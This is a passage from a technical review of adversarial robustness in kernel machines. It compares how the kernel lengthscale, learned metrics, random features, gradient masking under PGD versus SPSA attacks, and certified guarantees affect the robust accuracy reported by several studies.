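| L∞ budget | Fixed kernel | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Learning the metric raised clean accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the learned model was already less robust at a budget of 4/255. With a Laplacian kernel, robust accuracy also declined over successive rounds of learning. On Fashion-MNIST, the final models were about as robust as those with a fixed kernel.

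This is probably because the stretched directions also help an adversary, since a small change along them now moves the input farther in kernel distance and changes the score more. This complicates the finding that shorter lengthscales help, because learning the metric shortens the lengthscale in those directions relative to the others, yet robustness falls.

### Random features and gradient-free checks

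Yadav and colleagues also tested random-feature models, whose features were randomly chosen waves. With Gaussian features, robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features, so they questioned how far Hassani and Javanmard's theory of overparametrisation applies in practice.

Gradient masking made Laplacian random features look even more robust at first. Testing with SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradient, revealed the masking. SPSA changes all the pixels by a tiny amount in random directions and estimates a gradient from the differences in the resulting scores. The table gives robust accuracy on KMNIST for a model with 50,000 Laplacian features.

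| L∞ budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the distribution of wave frequencies. The Laplacian kernel requires some extremely high frequencies, which add fine ripples to the score. The exact gradient follows these ripples, whereas SPSA compares scores at points a small distance apart, so many of the ripples cancel.

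SPSA reduced the accuracy of ordinary kernel machines less than PGD did. At 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, for example, Laplacian kernel ridge regression was 78.6% accurate under SPSA and 66.3% accurate under PGD. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models do not mask their gradients.

That conclusion is too strong. For most of the budgets, SPSA compared scores at two points only 0.056 apart in L2 distance. On a smooth function, this gives a noisy estimate of the same gradient that PGD uses. If the score is flat, or its gradient points away from the other class, both attacks fail for the same reason. Han and Rubinstein's SVMs with short lengthscales looked robust because of this kind of failure. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth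 loss surfaces, but a smooth surface can still be flat.

The risk depends on both the kernel and the lengthscale. Suppose an input's nearest training image is at distance 5 and the nearest one from another class is at distance 9. At ℓ = 1, a Laplacian kernel gives the nearer image about 55 times as much weight, so the other class still has some influence on the gradient. Under a Gaussian kernel, the ratio is about 10¹². At ℓ = 0.1, the ratio is about 10¹⁷ even under the Laplacian kernel, and the other class's location has almost no effect on the gradient. The searches for kernel ridge regression included lengthscales as short as 0.05.

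A search that uses only predicted classes, or perturbations transferred from another model, would be a better check. Without such a check, the robust accuracies at short lengthscales are only upper limits, and the true values could be much lower.

### Why the studies disagree

The guarantee by Smith and colleagues can only underestimate robustness, while the attacks by Yadav and colleagues can only overestimate it. Both errors can grow as the lengthscale shrinks. In the example with training inputs at 0 and 1, the simpler norm-times-distance guarantee underestimates robustness by more as the lengthscale shrinks.

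| ℓ | Guaranteed distance | True decision distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The longest lengthscale is the most robust according to the guarantee but the least robust according to the earlier gradient attack on the two-feature version of this example. At ℓ = 1, the attack's first step points within 4 degrees of the shortest route to the boundary, but at ℓ = 0.1 the attack never reaches the boundary, even though the boundary is in the same place at every lengthscale.

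The guarantee by Smith and colleagues also loosens at short lengthscales. With a grid spacing of 0.1 in three dimensions, the allowance for peaks between grid points multiplies the bound by 1.004 at ℓ = 1 and by 1.45 at ℓ = 0.1. Han and Rubinstein's experiments confirm that attacks can fail at short lengthscales. These two errors may explain the disagreement, but this is conjecture because neither group compared a guarantee with a strong attack on the same models at several lengthscales.

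The kind of perturbation also matters. Grosse and colleagues tested this in part by keeping their models fixed and changing only the attack. This changed which lengthscale performed best. The perturbations in the other two studies differ even more. Changing 76 pixels over their whole range can produce an L2 distance of 8.7, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 784-pixel image allows at most 0.88. A lengthscale that protects against small changes to every pixel may not be the best protection against large changes to a few. Nobody has tested the same kernel machines against both kinds of perturbation.

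Varying ℓ while holding λ constant also changes how strongly the penalty acts. Once the kernel is wide enough, increasing ℓ further makes the same λ a stronger penalty on every pattern of labels that is not nearly constant. At shorter lengthscales, increasing ℓ can instead weaken the penalty on patterns in which neighbouring inputs share a label. In the earlier three-point example, a penalty of nλ = 0.1 left the middle class intact at ℓ = 0.5 but removed it at ℓ = 2. Some of the long-lengthscale models that Yadav and colleagues trained may therefore have done badly because λ was too large for them. The effect of ℓ on the penalty is mathematically certain, but its importance in their experiments is untested. Choosing λ separately for each ℓ and comparing models with equal clean accuracy could settle the question.

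The data also matter, since Smith and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues each found different patterns on different datasets with the same method. A plausible reason is that the classes are better separated in some datasets than in others. In theory, a short lengthscale is safe when opposite classes are far apart and each test input has a close training neighbour of its own class. Training examples can cover a space of four banknote features much more easily than one of hundreds of pixels, which fits the banknote exception. But none of the three studies compared these distances with the best lengthscale, so this explanation also remains a conjecture.
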